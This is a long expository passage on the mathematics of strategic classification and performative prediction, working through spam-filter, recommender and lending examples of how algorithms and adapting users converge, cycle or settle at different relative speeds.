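The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, a weaker requirement than curvature, doesn't prevent cycling either. It requires a side's slope to be steep whenever that side could still gain a lot by moving. For a single player, this ensures that gradient descent reaches the minimum. But in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) constructed a game in which both sides meet the condition and still cycle, and another in which this happens even though one side has full curvature.

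The same two sides could settle from one starting point and cycle from another. In *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent–ascent and associated particle system*, Seo, Shin and colleagues (2026) considered features that wrap around, as the time of day does. They proved that two distributions with jitter converge exponentially to the equilibrium if they start close enough to it, whatever the curvature of the coupling loss. A version of Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien's game, in which the two sides can cycle, also works in this setting.

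### The filter and the spammers at equal speed

In the two-number example, old spam is at 0 and the spammers' natural style is at 1. With α = 2 and equal speeds, the spammers' style z and the filter's target x follow the equations

dz/dt = 2 − x − z

dx/dt = z − 2x

Both are zero only at z = 4/3 and x = 2/3. The spammers end up a third of a unit beyond their natural style, and the filter ends up halfway between them and the old spam.

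To see how they get there, write u for z − 4/3 and v for x − 2/3:

du/dt = −u − v

dv/dt = u − 2v

The rates r satisfy r² + 3r + 3 = 0, so r = (−3 ± i√3)/2. Because the rates have an imaginary part, the two sides oscillate around the equilibrium, which they could not do in the aligned version. The oscillation dies out because the real part, −1.5, is negative.

If the filter starts at 0 and the spammers at 1, the spammers pass 4/3 at about t = 0.6 and reach 1.39 at t = 1.2. They then turn back, because the filter has moved towards them and reduced the reward for an unnatural style. The filter overshoots too, but by less than 0.01. The swings shrink by a factor of about 50,000 over a full oscillation, which takes about 7.3 units of time, so only the spammers' first overshoot would be noticeable.

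The example also shows the cancellation in the proof. Half the squared distance to the equilibrium, (u² + v²)/2, changes at the rate

u(−u − v) + v(u − 2v) = −u² − 2v²

The two products of u and v cancel, and the remainder is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. The theorem guarantees a decay rate of at least 1 here, and the actual rate is 1.5. F falls from 0.5 to slightly below 1/3 and then rises back to 1/3.

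### Why the actual losses do not cancel

The filter and the spammers push F in opposite directions, but the filter doesn't necessarily lose what the spammers gain, because F includes private terms that affect only one side's welfare. F counts the filter's trouble with old spam, x²/2, as a gain for the spammers, although they get nothing from it. It also counts the spammers' penalty for moving, (z − 1)², as a gain for the filter. Neither side can change the other's private term, so counting that term as a gain doesn't affect what either side does, but each term does affect how well off its own side is.

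| State | Filter's cost | Spammers' cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, z = 1 (start) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| x = 2/3, z = 4/3 (equilibrium) | 0.444 | −0.111 | 0.333 |
| x = 1/2, z = 1 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.125 |

Adding the filter's and the spammers' losses together cancels the coupling loss and leaves the private terms. Between the start and the equilibrium, the filter gains about 0.06 and the spammers lose about 0.39. The net loss of about 0.33 arises because the filter catches old spam less well and the spammers write messages that sell less.

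The state in the last row is better for both sides than the equilibrium, so the game is not zero-sum. They can't stay in that state without an agreement, because the spammers would gain by moving further from the filter.

The conflict can also harm people outside it. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), everyone with a score of at least 50 is qualified, but the threat of gaming leads the decision-maker to raise the cutoff to 52. Qualified people with scores of 50 or 51 then have to spend effort to reach 52, and nobody else benefits from that effort.

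Brückner and colleagues object to the zero-sum assumption on more basic grounds. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, whereas an email provider wants to catch spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail. These goals conflict but are not exact opposites, so a filter designed for the most harmful possible spammer may do worse than necessary against real ones. The objection also limits the convergence theorem, whose proof needs the coupling terms to cancel exactly. *Monotone Multispecies Flows* (Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that for more general cost functions, convergence depends on how the sides affect each other as well as on the curvature on each side.

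## The case that their interests overlap only in part

The interests of a video platform and its viewers rarely match completely, and even those of an email provider and a spammer aren't completely opposed. The platform earns money from viewers' attention, but viewers are glad to give only some of that attention and regret giving the rest. The platform's interest may therefore match theirs for one clip and conflict with it for the next. Users' interests also differ from one another. Loan applicants who would repay benefit from an accurate credit score, unlike those who wouldn't.

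The objectives of an algorithm and its users are *partly shared* when they are neither identical nor exactly opposed. This probably describes most platforms better than either extreme, but it is harder to analyse because the two sides no longer lower a single energy, as they do when their objectives are identical, and the coupling between them no longer cancels, as it does when their objectives are exactly opposed.

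### Starting a song and stopping it

A single user can have conflicting interests. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, divides each user's choices between two processes that psychologists call system 2 and system 1. The deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive system 1 then determines for how long. The platform earns more the longer the user stays, but the item's value to the user doesn't have to rise with the time spent.

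Shirali's examples include a person at work who wants calm music but is also a fan of singer X, whose songs are absorbing and distracting. If they start one of X's songs, autoplay keeps them listening for a long time. A chatbot that charges per call can create the same conflict. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer wants a quick answer.

The algorithm in this model maximises total engagement. It has information on how common each type of user is and how each type behaves, and it updates its estimate of the current user's type whenever that person accepts or refuses a recommendation. Shirali proved that its best policy is based on a weighted sum. Each type has a weight, which is positive if X brings in more expected listening time from that type than calm music does. The algorithm multiplies each weight by the probability that the user belongs to that type, adds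 the results, and recommends X if the total is zero or more.

A listener who prefers calm music therefore won't necessarily get it. Suppose such a listener stays for two hours on average after accepting X, and for one hour when offered calm music. Calm music then earns the platform more only if the listener refuses X more than half the time.

The platform also has a reason to try X first. Suppose it values each recommendation at 0.9 times the one before, fans of X accept everything, and calm listeners always refuse X. Starting with X yields 20 discounted hours from a fan and 9 from a calm listener, who refuses once and gets calm music from then on. Playing only calm music yields 10 from either. The platform therefore starts with X unless more than 10/11 of its users (about 91%) are calm listeners.

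For a calm listener in the minority, refusing X is an investment. Let calm music be worth 1 per recommendation and X be worth 0.8, and let the listener value each recommendation at δ times the one before. Accepting X every time is worth 0.8/(1 − δ) in total. Refusing it once and then getting calm music is worth δ/(1 − δ), so refusing pays only if δ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead the user takes into account. Users steer the algorithm only if

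horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(a) is the value of the tempting item and r(b) that of the better one. Here the threshold is 5 recommendations. If X were worth 0.95, it would be 20. Users need the most foresight when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, because each refusal then costs a lot and gains little per later recommendation. Listeners who don't look far enough ahead lose 0.2 at every recommendation for as long as they use the service, whereas those who do lose only a fixed amount at the start.

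A signal that takes the listener a little effort can lower the threshold. Suppose clicking a "not interested" button reduces the listener's payoff by 0.1. The listener can click it and still enjoy X just under half the time while steering the platform. The click shows the platform what type of user they are, and the reduced listening gives it a reason to switch. With these numbers, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps less when X is more tempting. If X held the listener ten times as long as calm music, even a button that took almost no effort would lower the threshold only to about 4.6, because the listener would have to give up almost all of X to make the platform switch.

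Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows every type's strategy. Real users often learn only afterwards which items they regret, so the actual burden may be heavier.

### Outguessing other users

Users gain from thinking ahead in Shirali's model because the platform personalises its recommendations. A lender applies the same scoring rule to everybody, and a single applicant can't noticeably change it. Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, asked whether users still gain from thinking ahead in that situation.

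The idea of *level-k thinking* comes from behavioural economics. A level-1 user responds to the current algorithm. A level-2 user assumes that everyone else is at level 1, works out how the algorithm will change after retraining on their data, and responds to that version. A level-3 user assumes that everyone else is at level 2, and so on.

The spam game with α = 2 shows the effect. The spammers' best position is z = 2 − x, and the filter's best setting is x = z/2. The filter starts at x = 0 and retrains fully each round. Level-1 spammers move to 2, and the filter retrains to 1. Level-2 spammers expect the filter to be at 1 and choose z = 1, so it retrains to only 0.5.

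| Filter's setting after | 0 rounds | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 spammers | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Level-2 spammers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.656 |

Both rows approach 2/3, the equilibrium from before. Each round halves the remaining distance with level-1 spammers and quarters it with level-2 spammers. In general, if a share p_k of users thinks at level k, each round multiplies the distance by at most

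p₁(εβ/γ) + p₂(εβ/γ)² + p₃(εβ/γ)³ + …

where εβ/γ is the ratio from Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for repeated retraining. It still has to be below 1, so deeper thinking speeds up convergence without making it possible under weaker conditions.

The users' payoff at equilibrium stays the same too. At a stable point, a level-2 user predicts that nothing will change, and so makes the same choice as a level-1 user. In a simulation based on credit data, Zhu and colleagues let applicants alter three of ten features, including their card balance and number of open credit lines. When a larger share of applicants were level-2, the lender's score settled faster, but at the same equilibrium.

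### What users gain by coordinating

A large group of users can change the data enough to alter the algorithm. Zhu and colleagues define the *benefit of coordination* as the users' average payoff under their best joint plan, which takes retraining into account, minus their average payoff at the selfish equilibrium.

This benefit is zero if the users' payoff is a fixed multiple of the platform's loss. Selfish choices are already the best joint plan when the objectives are aligned, and when they are opposed, the group would lose as much by submitting worse data as it would gain by moving the algorithm. The match has to be exact. In the spam game it is not, because the filter also has to catch old spam, which the spammers don't care about. If they jointly held back to z = 8/7 instead of 4/3, their cost would fall from −0.111 to −0.143.

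Users can gain much more by coordinating when they and the platform care about the same predictions for different reasons. In one example from the paper, a platform wants to predict the labels users report, and the users want its predictions to match a target of their own. They can change their labels without penalty. If everyone reports the target as their label, the platform learns to predict it, but one user doing this alone would achieve nothing.

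Zhu and colleagues measure how far the two objectives can be made to work together with an alignment term, Φ. When the algorithm setting is a single number, it is

Φ = (slope of the users' payoff in x) × (slope of the platform's loss in x) / (curvature of the platform's loss in x)

Each quantity is an average at the selfish equilibrium's setting. The first slope and the curvature use the selfish data, and the second slope uses the coordinated data. The first slope is zero if users have nothing to gain from a small change in x, and the second is zero if the coordinated data give the platform no reason to change x. Φ is larger when the loss is flatter, because the same push then moves the algorithm further. Under conditions on how payoffs respond to the users' plan, the benefit of coordination is at most Φ²/(2m), where m measures how strongly the users' payoff curves downwards as they shift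 from the selfish plan to the joint one.

A version of the video feed illustrates this. The recommender's cost is still (x − z)²/2 + x²/2, with news at 0 and celebrities at 1. The viewers now care about what the feed offers rather than how well it predicts them, so their cost is (x − 1)²/2 + (z − 1)². A viewer acting alone can't change x, so they watch what they like, z = 1. The feed settles at x = 0.5, and the viewers' cost is 0.125.

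If all the viewers exaggerate a little and watch at z = 10/9, the feed moves to 5/9. Their cost falls to 1/9, a gain of 1/72, or about 0.014. The same figure follows from Φ:

- At x = 0.5, the users' payoff rises by 0.5 per unit of x.
- On the coordinated data, the slope of the platform's loss at x = 0.5 is (0.5 − 10/9) + 0.5 = −1/9.
- The curvature of the platform's loss is 2, so Φ = 0.5 × (−1/9) / 2 = −1/36.
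- With m = 1/36, the bound is Φ²/(2m) = 1/72.

The bound equals the actual gain here because all the costs are quadratic. The recommender is worse off as a result, with its cost rising from 0.25 to about 0.31. The plan is also hard to maintain, because each viewer would do slightly better by watching what they like while the others exaggerate.

A larger group doesn't always do better for its members. Zhu and colleagues simulated a group of loan applicants who gained exactly what the lender lost and who misreported either their age or their number of dependents. Members did best when the group was tiny, and the lender's retraining worked against them more as the group grew. In another simulation, the group tried to move the lender's model to a particular target with a plan designed for a certain group size. Members' payoffs rose until the group reached that size and then fell, because a larger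 group pushed the model past the target.

When the researchers varied how far the applicants' goals differed from the lender's in simulations, Φ also tracked the benefit of coordination. This is encouraging because those simulations didn't meet the theorem's conditions. But the simulated groups knew the lender's loss and the population's data, which a real group would have to estimate.

### Several groups, each with its own cost

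A platform usually deals with several groups at once, and sometimes with rival platforms. In *Monotone Multispecies Flows*, Conger and colleagues allow any number of populations and algorithms, each of which moves downhill on its own cost. Their condition for convergence is called *λ-monotonicity*. Take any two states of the whole system, and pair up the members of each population in the cheapest way, as for the Wasserstein-2 distance. The costs are λ-monotone if

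the sum, over all populations and algorithms, of the average of (z − z′) · (slope at z − slope at z′) ≥ λ × distance²

Here z and z′ are the paired positions, and each slope is the slope of the group's own cost in the corresponding state. The condition means that when everyone moves downhill, any two runs of the system approach each other at a rate of at least λ. If λ is positive and the solutions are sufficiently regular, the system converges exponentially to a single steady state, which is also the only Nash equilibrium.

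For two sides described by one number each, λ depends on three quantities. Let c₁ and c₂ be the curvature of each side's cost in its own position. Let s be the sum of the two cross-effects, meaning how much each side's slope changes when the other side moves by one unit. Then

λ = (c₁ + c₂)/2 − ½√((c₁ − c₂)² + s²)

With positive curvatures, λ is positive if 4c₁c₂ is larger than s². The table lists this condition with the earlier ones and gives the values for the two-number games with α = 2. The partly shared game is the one in which viewers care about what the feed offers.

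| Objectives | Condition for convergence to one steady state | c₁ (users) | c₂ (algorithm) | s | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | λ1 + min(λ2 + κ, αλ̃) > 0 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 1.38 |
| Partly shared | the costs are λ-monotone with λ > 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Opposed | αλ̃ > Λ1, and the algorithm's cost curves upwards in x | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The partly shared game has the fastest guaranteed convergence of the three, so partial overlap doesn't have to make a system less stable. When objectives are partly shared, the cross-effects generally don't cancel as they do when objectives are opposed, so each side's own curvature has to outweigh what remains of them.

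Two sides can fail to converge even when each has a cost with a single lowest point, as Conger and colleagues show with a two-population example. For instance, suppose both sides share the coupling cost 2uv, so that the side at u has cost u²/2 + 2uv and the side at v has cost v²/2 + 2uv. Each side has one best response to the other, but s is 4, so s² exceeds 4c₁c₂ and the gap between u and v grows exponentially. If the coupling costs are opposed instead, with −2uv in the second cost, s is zero and both sides converge to 0.

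The theorem assumes that all groups adapt at comparable speeds. Conger and colleagues note that a large difference in speed can change the steady state itself when interests are not exactly opposed.

They also simulated two banks that received both valid and fraudulent requests to open accounts. Applicants favoured the bank that served them better, and the banks updated their classifiers. The costs weren't λ-monotone, but the system still appeared to converge. In one version, the fraudsters also tried not to resemble one another. Partway through that run, the bank that started with the worse classifier had 58% of the fraudsters and 11% of the valid applicants. When the fraudsters didn't try to differ from one another, it had 52% and 25%. The fraudsters' influence on one another therefore affected how well each bank competed.

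Conger and colleagues had already simulated a mixture of partners and opponents in their 2023 paper. They took the loan classifier and let the previously fixed group, the people who should be approved, adapt as well. This group's changes lowered the classifier's loss, while changes by the people who should be rejected raised it. Both groups moved towards higher scores. The first group's move helped the classifier tell the two apart, but the highest scorers in the second group moved far enough to be wrongly approved. Both groups and the classifier appeared to have settled by t = 20.

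The proofs in that paper don't cover two adapting groups, so this run shows that such a system can settle, but not that it always will. It also shows why treating the whole population as either allied with or opposed to the classifier can mislead. The people who deserved approval had interests aligned with the classifier's goal, but they too had to change their features, partly because others were imitating them.

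### Predictions that could fail

Critics could object that some mixture of shared and conflicting interests would fit any result, because researchers could attribute honest signals from users to the interests they share with the platform and manipulation to the interests that conflict. The objection is correct if researchers infer those interests from the same behaviour they want to explain. If they measure the interests first, for example by asking people to rate items and recording how long they stay, the models' predictions could turn out to be false.

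Shirali's model predicts that equally patient users will refuse a tempting item less often the closer its value is to that of the better item. It also predicts that, among items of equal value, a "not interested" button will help least with those that hold people longest. Evidence that refusals don't depend on the items' relative value, or that the button works best on the most absorbing content, would count against the model. The participants in Cen and colleagues' study who said they ignored content they liked resemble the calm listener, but a proper test would also need to measure how much they valued the alternatives. Field data that compare engagement with stated preferences come closer to such a test.

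If Zhu and colleagues are right, users who outguess others but act alone will keep no advantage once the algorithm has settled. Evidence that they did keep one would count against the model. So would evidence that members of a group whose objectives are exactly opposed to the algorithm's gained more as the group grew.

The convergence theorem's prediction could also turn out to be wrong. Suppose a platform launches in two similar cities with different initial settings, and the measured costs are λ-monotone. The settings and the users' behaviour should then become the same in both cities. If they stayed different, either the cost measurements would be wrong or people wouldn't be adapting in the gradual way the theorem assumes.

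## What changes when one side adapts much faster

When a spam filter retrains every couple of hours, the style of spam hardly changes between updates. Families who apply for a benefit may have years to adjust to its rules before the government revises them. In both cases, the faster side is nearly always at its best response to the slower side, so one can analyze the interaction by tracking only the slower side.

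When the two sides have opposed objectives and the curvature condition holds, their relative speed affects the path they take and their losses along the way, but not where they settle. If the penalty for moving is too small for the condition to hold, relative speed can determine whether they settle at all.

### A fast algorithm

Let b(ρ) be the algorithm's best response to the population ρ, meaning the x that minimises F(ρ, x). In the fast-algorithm regime x equals b(ρ) at every moment, and only the population's equation remains:

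∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρ ∇[f1(z, b(ρ)) − α log(ρ/ρ̃) − ∫ W(z − z′) dρ(z′)])

Users still move towards the positions with the highest payoff, as they do when both sides adapt at the same speed. But every shift in the population now immediately changes the algorithm's setting, and with it the payoff at each position.

Conger and colleagues proved that if αλ̃ is larger than Λ1, the function F_b(ρ) = F(ρ, b(ρ)) has a single maximum and the population approaches it exponentially:

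W₂(ρ(t), ρ_∞) ≤ c e^(−(αλ̃ − Λ1)t)

Here ρ_∞ is the population at the maximum, and c depends on the starting point. The shortfall in F_b shrinks at twice this rate. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm's best response stays within a fixed distance of zero whatever the users do.

### A fast population

Let r(x) be the population's best response to the setting x, meaning the ρ that maximises F(ρ, x). If users don't influence one another, it has an explicit formula:

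r(x)(z) = ρ̃(z) e^(f1(z, x)/α) / (a constant that makes the shares add up to 1)

Users therefore gather where the algorithm's loss is high, and more strongly when α is small. If the loss at one position is 0.7α higher than at another, the ratio of users at the first position to users at the second is about twice the ratio in the reference distribution.

The algorithm follows the slope of its loss on this population:

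dx/dt = −∇ₓF(ρ, x), evaluated at ρ = r(x)

In this regime the setting converges to a single point x_∞:

‖x(t) − x_∞‖ ≤ e^(−(λ1 + λ2 + κ)t) × ‖x(0) − x_∞‖

In the 2024 version by Conger and colleagues, λ1 only has to be the smallest curvature of the coupling loss in x, with z held fixed. The theorem still requires the curvature condition, but the margin by which it holds doesn't affect the rate. With the logarithmic loss, λ1 and λ2 are zero, so the guaranteed rate comes entirely from κ. At κ = 0.05, the remaining distance halves at least once every 14 units of the algorithm's time.

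The theorem for equal speeds guarantees the smaller of these two rates. When one side adapts much faster, the overall rate depends only on the slower side.

### Why the slower side needs no foresight

A slow algorithm in this model follows the slope of its loss as if its users would not change, although they will respond at once. One might expect this mistake to send it in the wrong direction.

For the function F, it doesn't. Suppose each side is a single number, and let F_r(x) = F(r(x), x) be the value of F once the users have responded. By the chain rule,

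dF_r/dx = (∂F/∂z) × r′(x) + ∂F/∂x

The users are at their best response, so F is at its highest point in z and ∂F/∂z is zero. The first term vanishes, and the slope of F_r is ∂F/∂x, which the algorithm was already following. F_r therefore falls until the algorithm stops moving. By the same reasoning, F_b rises until the population stops moving, so neither regime can cycle.

Economists call this the envelope theorem. Conger and colleagues call their version a Danskin-type result, after John Danskin, who wrote a 1967 book on max-min problems. When a distribution replaces z, the first variation of F at the best response has the same value wherever there are users, instead of being zero. The shares of users always add up to 1, so a gain in one place comes with an equal loss elsewhere, and the contribution again cancels.

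The argument requires r(x) to change smoothly with x. The 2023 paper assumed this and proved it only for special cases, such as when the influence between users is bounded and α is large. In the 2024 paper, Conger and colleagues removed the assumption with a technique called Γ-convergence, which gives conditions for the solutions of a sequence of optimisation problems to approach the solution of the limiting problem. They instead had to assume upper limits on the strength of the coupling and on the curvature of both the reference distribution's logarithm and the influence between users.

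The two rates come from the curvature of the reduced functions. For a fast population, each possible population gives a curve in x, and F_r is the upper envelope of these curves. Each curve bends upwards by at least λ1 + λ2 + κ, so the envelope does too. For a fast algorithm, F_b bends downwards by at least αλ̃ − Λ1, as F would with x fixed. The algorithm's response can only increase this downward curvature, because an algorithm that follows the users reduces what they gain by moving.

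All of this depends on both sides acting on the same function F. If their cost functions don't sum to zero, the slower side doesn't follow the slope of any reduced function the two sides share, and the outcome can depend on which side is faster. The outcome can also change if the slower side plans ahead.

### Why both regimes end at the same point

If the algorithm adapts much faster, the population maximizes over ρ the minimum of F over x. If the population adapts much faster, the algorithm minimizes over x the maximum of F over ρ. The max-min never exceeds the min-max, but it can be smaller, in which case the two regimes would have different endpoints.

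A Nash equilibrium (ρ\*, x\*) rules this out, because for every ρ and x

F(ρ, x\*) ≤ F(ρ\*, x\*) ≤ F(ρ\*, x)

The left inequality implies that the algorithm can keep F at or below F(ρ\*, x\*) by choosing x\*, so the min-max is no higher than that value. The right inequality implies that the users can keep F at or above it by choosing ρ\*, so the max-min is no lower. The min-max and max-min are therefore equal. Since each reduced function has only one best point, both regimes end at (ρ\*, x\*).

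### The filter and the spammers at unequal speeds

In the two-number example with α = 2, the filter's best response is x = z/2 and the spammers' is z = 2 − x. Substituting each into the other side's equation gives

fast filter: dz/dt = 2 − 1.5z

fast spammers: dx/dt = 2 − 3x

The solutions settle at z = 4/3 and x = 2/3, the equilibrium from before, at rates of 1.5 and 3. The formulas in the theorems give only 1 and 2. (The squared mismatch doesn't satisfy the assumption that b(ρ) stays bounded, so for the fast filter the formula is a comparison rather than a guarantee.)

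The difference comes from how the fast side reacts. When the filter is faster and the spammers move one unit further out, the filter follows by half a unit. The spammers' reward for moving still further then grows by only 0.5 instead of 1, while their penalty grows by 2, which leaves a restoring force of 1.5. When the spammers are faster and the filter moves one unit towards them, they retreat a full unit towards the old spam, which adds 1 to the filter's curvature of 2.

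The table covers the speeds in between. The filter starts at 0 and the spammers at 1. The rates use a time scale on which the slower side always has speed 1.

| Relative speed | Spammers' furthest position | Oscillation | Slowest rate of decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers infinitely faster | 2 | no | 3 |
| Spammers 10 times faster | 1.72 | no | 3.55 |
| Equal speeds | 1.39 | yes | 1.5 |
| Filter 10 times faster | 1.33 | no | 1.54 |
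| Filter infinitely faster | 1.33 | no | 1.5 |

If the filter adapts s times as fast as the spammers, the rates r, measured in the spammers' time units, satisfy r² + (1 + 2s)r + 3s = 0. These rates have an imaginary part, and so produce oscillation, only if s is between about 0.13 and 1.87. The oscillation therefore disappears once the filter is about twice as fast as the spammers, or the spammers are about seven and a half times as fast as the filter.

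Fast spammers still overshoot once. They jump from 1 to 2 while the filter is still aimed at old spam, then retreat as it adapts. The filter's loss rises from 0.5 to 2 when they jump, then falls to 0.444 at equilibrium. If the filter is fast instead, it moves to 0.5 before the spammers respond, which cuts its loss to 0.25. The loss then rises to 0.444 as they move away.

So adapting faster doesn't improve the filter's performance at equilibrium, but the filter does much better before it gets there. If spammers keep inventing new tricks, each of which starts the process again, its performance before equilibrium may matter more than its final performance.

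The fast filter's first move also takes the system to x = 1/2 and z = 1, which is better for both sides than the equilibrium. The system doesn't stay there, because the spammers still gain by moving outwards.

### When moving is cheap

The curvature condition in this example is α > 1. Suppose moving becomes cheaper, with α = 0.8:

dz/dt = 0.2z − x + 0.8

dx/dt = s(z − 2x)

The spammers now have no best response to a fixed filter, so the fast-population regime doesn't exist. Yet both speeds are still zero at z = 8/3 and x = 4/3. The two sides return to this point after a small disturbance if

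0.2 − 2s < 0

which means that the filter must move at more than a tenth of the spammers' speed. At exactly a tenth they circle forever, and each round takes about 26 units of the spammers' time. At a twentieth, the swings double in size about every 14 units.

When the filter is very fast, it moves half a unit for each unit the spammers move, so their reward grows by 0.5 per unit. Their penalty grows by α = 0.8, and the system converges at a rate of 0.3, the difference between the two. Extra speed eventually stops helping, since convergence is faster, at a rate of 0.44, when both sides adapt at equal speeds. If α is below 0.5, no filter is fast enough to bring convergence, because the reward outgrows the penalty even when the filter reacts instantly.

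The steady state at α = 0.8 isn't a Nash equilibrium. With the filter fixed at 4/3, the spammers would gain by moving in either direction from 8/3. They stay only because the filter adjusts before they can gain from moving. The argument for a common endpoint therefore doesn't apply, and one regime converges while the other diverges.

An appendix to the 2023 paper contains a sharper rate for the fast-algorithm regime that includes the algorithm's reaction:

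αλ̃ − Λ1 + σ²/(κ + Λ1 + Λ2)

Here σ is a lower limit on how strongly x affects the slope of the coupling loss in z, and Λ2 is the largest curvature of the fixed group's loss in x. In the example, σ, Λ1 and Λ2 are all 1 and κ is 0, so the formula gives 0.8 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.3, exactly the rate above. Conger and colleagues derived the formula as an improvement for cases where αλ̃ already exceeds Λ1, which it doesn't in the example.

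A more serious limit of the formula is that the extra term depends on the algorithm following the users, which it can do only if they move in the same direction. If half the spammers become more formal and half become chattier by the same amount, their average doesn't change and the filter has nothing to follow. The appendix applies the term too broadly, to every movement of the population.

The two-number model hides this problem because its population moves as a block. In the full model with the same costs, a fast filter would bring the spammers' average to 8/3 at a rate of 0.3, but their variance v would follow

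dv/dt = 0.4v + 1.6

If the variance starts at 1, it reaches about 33 after five units of time and keeps growing. A platform that tracked only the average would conclude that the spammers had settled. The original condition, αλ̃ > Λ1, prevents this growth because it restrains each user whatever the others do.

### A classifier at three speeds

Conger and colleagues ran the full model with a classifier and its users adapting at three relative speeds. The adapting users' correct label was 0, but they wanted 1. Their chance of getting it followed the same S-shaped curve as before, with b = 3. The weights were α = 0.1 and κ = 0.05, and users didn't influence one another. All the runs started from the same state.

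When the population adapted much faster than the classifier and so stayed close to its best response, many users quickly moved past the classifier's threshold. The classifier then raised the threshold, and some of these users moved back. When the classifier adapted much faster and so stayed at its best response, the group beyond the threshold grew slowly to its final size without overshooting. At equal speeds, the group grew past its final size and then shrank, but it overshot by less than with a fast population.

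These patterns match those in the two-number table, and the final distribution had the same shape whether the population or the classifier was fast. The agreement is informative because the theorems don't cover these runs. The population ended up with two peaks, which is impossible when the curvature condition holds. But the simulation uses only one set of weights, so it can't show how far the condition can be violated before the endpoints differ.

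Conger and colleagues conclude that relative speed matters to anyone who wants to limit volatility. A lender that updated its algorithm infrequently would make many bad loans for a time. When it corrected the algorithm, applicants who had padded their files would lose what they had gained. Frequent updates would avoid most of this.

### Retraining on four samples

Frequent updates also have a drawback, because the quality of a best response depends on the data used to compute it. The theorems assume that the algorithm knows the whole population. In another simulation, Conger and colleagues instead let the classifier draw a small random sample from the adapting users and another from the fixed group at each update. They compared samples of 4 with samples of 40.

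When the classifier moved gradually by gradient descent, at the same speed as the population, the sample size made no visible difference (with α = 0.05 and κ = 1). When the classifier jumped to its best response each time, both it and the population behaved differently with 4 samples than with 40. According to the researchers, fully optimising a poor estimate makes the classifier vary wildly from one step to the next, whereas gradient descent steps only need to be right on average.

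In the spam filter example, adapting in small steps can cut the sampling error about tenfold. Suppose the spammers' styles have a variance of 1 and the filter already knows the old spam exactly. The average of 4 messages typically misses the true average by 0.5, so a filter that jumps to half the sample average is typically off by 0.25. With 40 messages, it is off by about 0.08. Now suppose the filter takes gradient steps of 0.01, the time step in Conger and colleagues' simulations, and draws a new sample at each step. Its typical error is then about 0.025 with 4 messages per sample and 0.008 with 40, because each setting reflects dozens of recent samples.

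A platform could also steady a fast algorithm by training it on older data, but those data describe users who have since changed their behavior. A fast algorithm therefore suits a spam filter that receives millions of new messages a day better than a small lender, which may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays.

### What is known for distributions in general

The results so far rely on curvature. Researchers have also studied games without it, in which both sides are distributions with random jitter. A platform in such a game would draw its setting at random from a distribution instead of using a single x. The jitter penalises each side for concentrating in one place and gives the game exactly one equilibrium, whatever the shape of the coupling loss. Mathematicians call the resulting motion *mean-field Langevin descent-ascent*.

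Chao Ma and Lexing Ying proved in 2022 that mean-field Langevin descent-ascent converges from any starting point if one side is always at its best response. In 2023 Yulong Lu extended this to finite speeds, provided that one side is sufficiently faster than the other. Lu's proof uses a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that a side with jitter settles exponentially fast when its opponent stands still. *Local Exponential Stability of Mean-Field Langevin Descent-Ascent in Wasserstein Space* (Seo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results.

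A large difference in speed can't replace that property. In the game with coupling loss xz and no other costs, the filter and the spammers circle at every speed ratio, and a faster filter only speeds up the circling. This happens because neither side has a best response to settle on.

Convergence is harder to prove when both sides update simultaneously at equal speed. Existing proofs of convergence from any starting point need extra structure, such as the strong curvature in the 2024 theorem by Conger and colleagues, or enough random noise to outweigh the coupling between the two sides. Other researchers changed the dynamics so that each side responds to a weighted average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of its current behaviour, which makes convergence possible without the curvature. For a platform, this would resemble training on a long history of data, which slows its reaction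 to users' latest tactics.

In 2024 Guillaume Wang and Lénaïc Chizat asked whether the original motion always converges when both sides adapt at the same speed, or at least does so from nearby starting points, and how quickly. Seo and colleagues answered the questions about nearby starting points with their local-stability theorem. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien found permanent cycles in one game, which shows that the motion doesn't always converge from every starting point. Together with Lu's result, this suggests that some games cycle when the sides are equally fast but settle when one side is fast enough.

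The local theorem holds because jitter creates curvature near the equilibrium even where the coupling loss has none. Let V(z) be a player's average loss at position z when the opponent plays its equilibrium distribution. The player's own equilibrium distribution is then proportional to e^(−V), so positions with a high loss are rare. Now let everyone at z start moving at velocity v(z). In one dimension, the curvature of the player's cost along this movement is the average, over the equilibrium distribution, of

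(v′ − vV′)²

This average of squares can't be negative, and Seo and colleagues show that it is zero only if nobody moves. They then prove that it stays above a fixed multiple of the average squared velocity. That multiple, the *spectral gap*, limits the guaranteed rate of convergence.

By continuity, most of this curvature remains close to the equilibrium. But two distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance and still have very different shapes, for instance if one is smooth and the other is made of thousands of tiny spikes. Jitter quickly smooths out such spikes, and the distance to the equilibrium can grow only by a limited factor in the meantime. A distribution that starts close enough to the equilibrium therefore reaches the region where the curvature governs the dynamics.

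The guaranteed rate can be very low. For features on a circle of length 1 and a coupling loss between 0 and M, the spectral gap is at least 4π²e^(−M). This lower bound is about 5.3 when M is 2 but only about 0.002 when M is 10, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the stakes rise relative to the jitter. The theorem also doesn't specify how close the two sides have to start, and establishes only that some such distance exists for each coupling loss.

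## When speed changes the outcome itself

Ride-sharing apps raise fares when drivers are scarce. In 2017 Möhlmann and Zalmanson reported that Uber drivers sometimes exploited this by logging off together, waiting for fares to surge and then logging back on. The drivers moved first and the pricing algorithm reacted, whereas in models of strategic classification the algorithm usually moves first.

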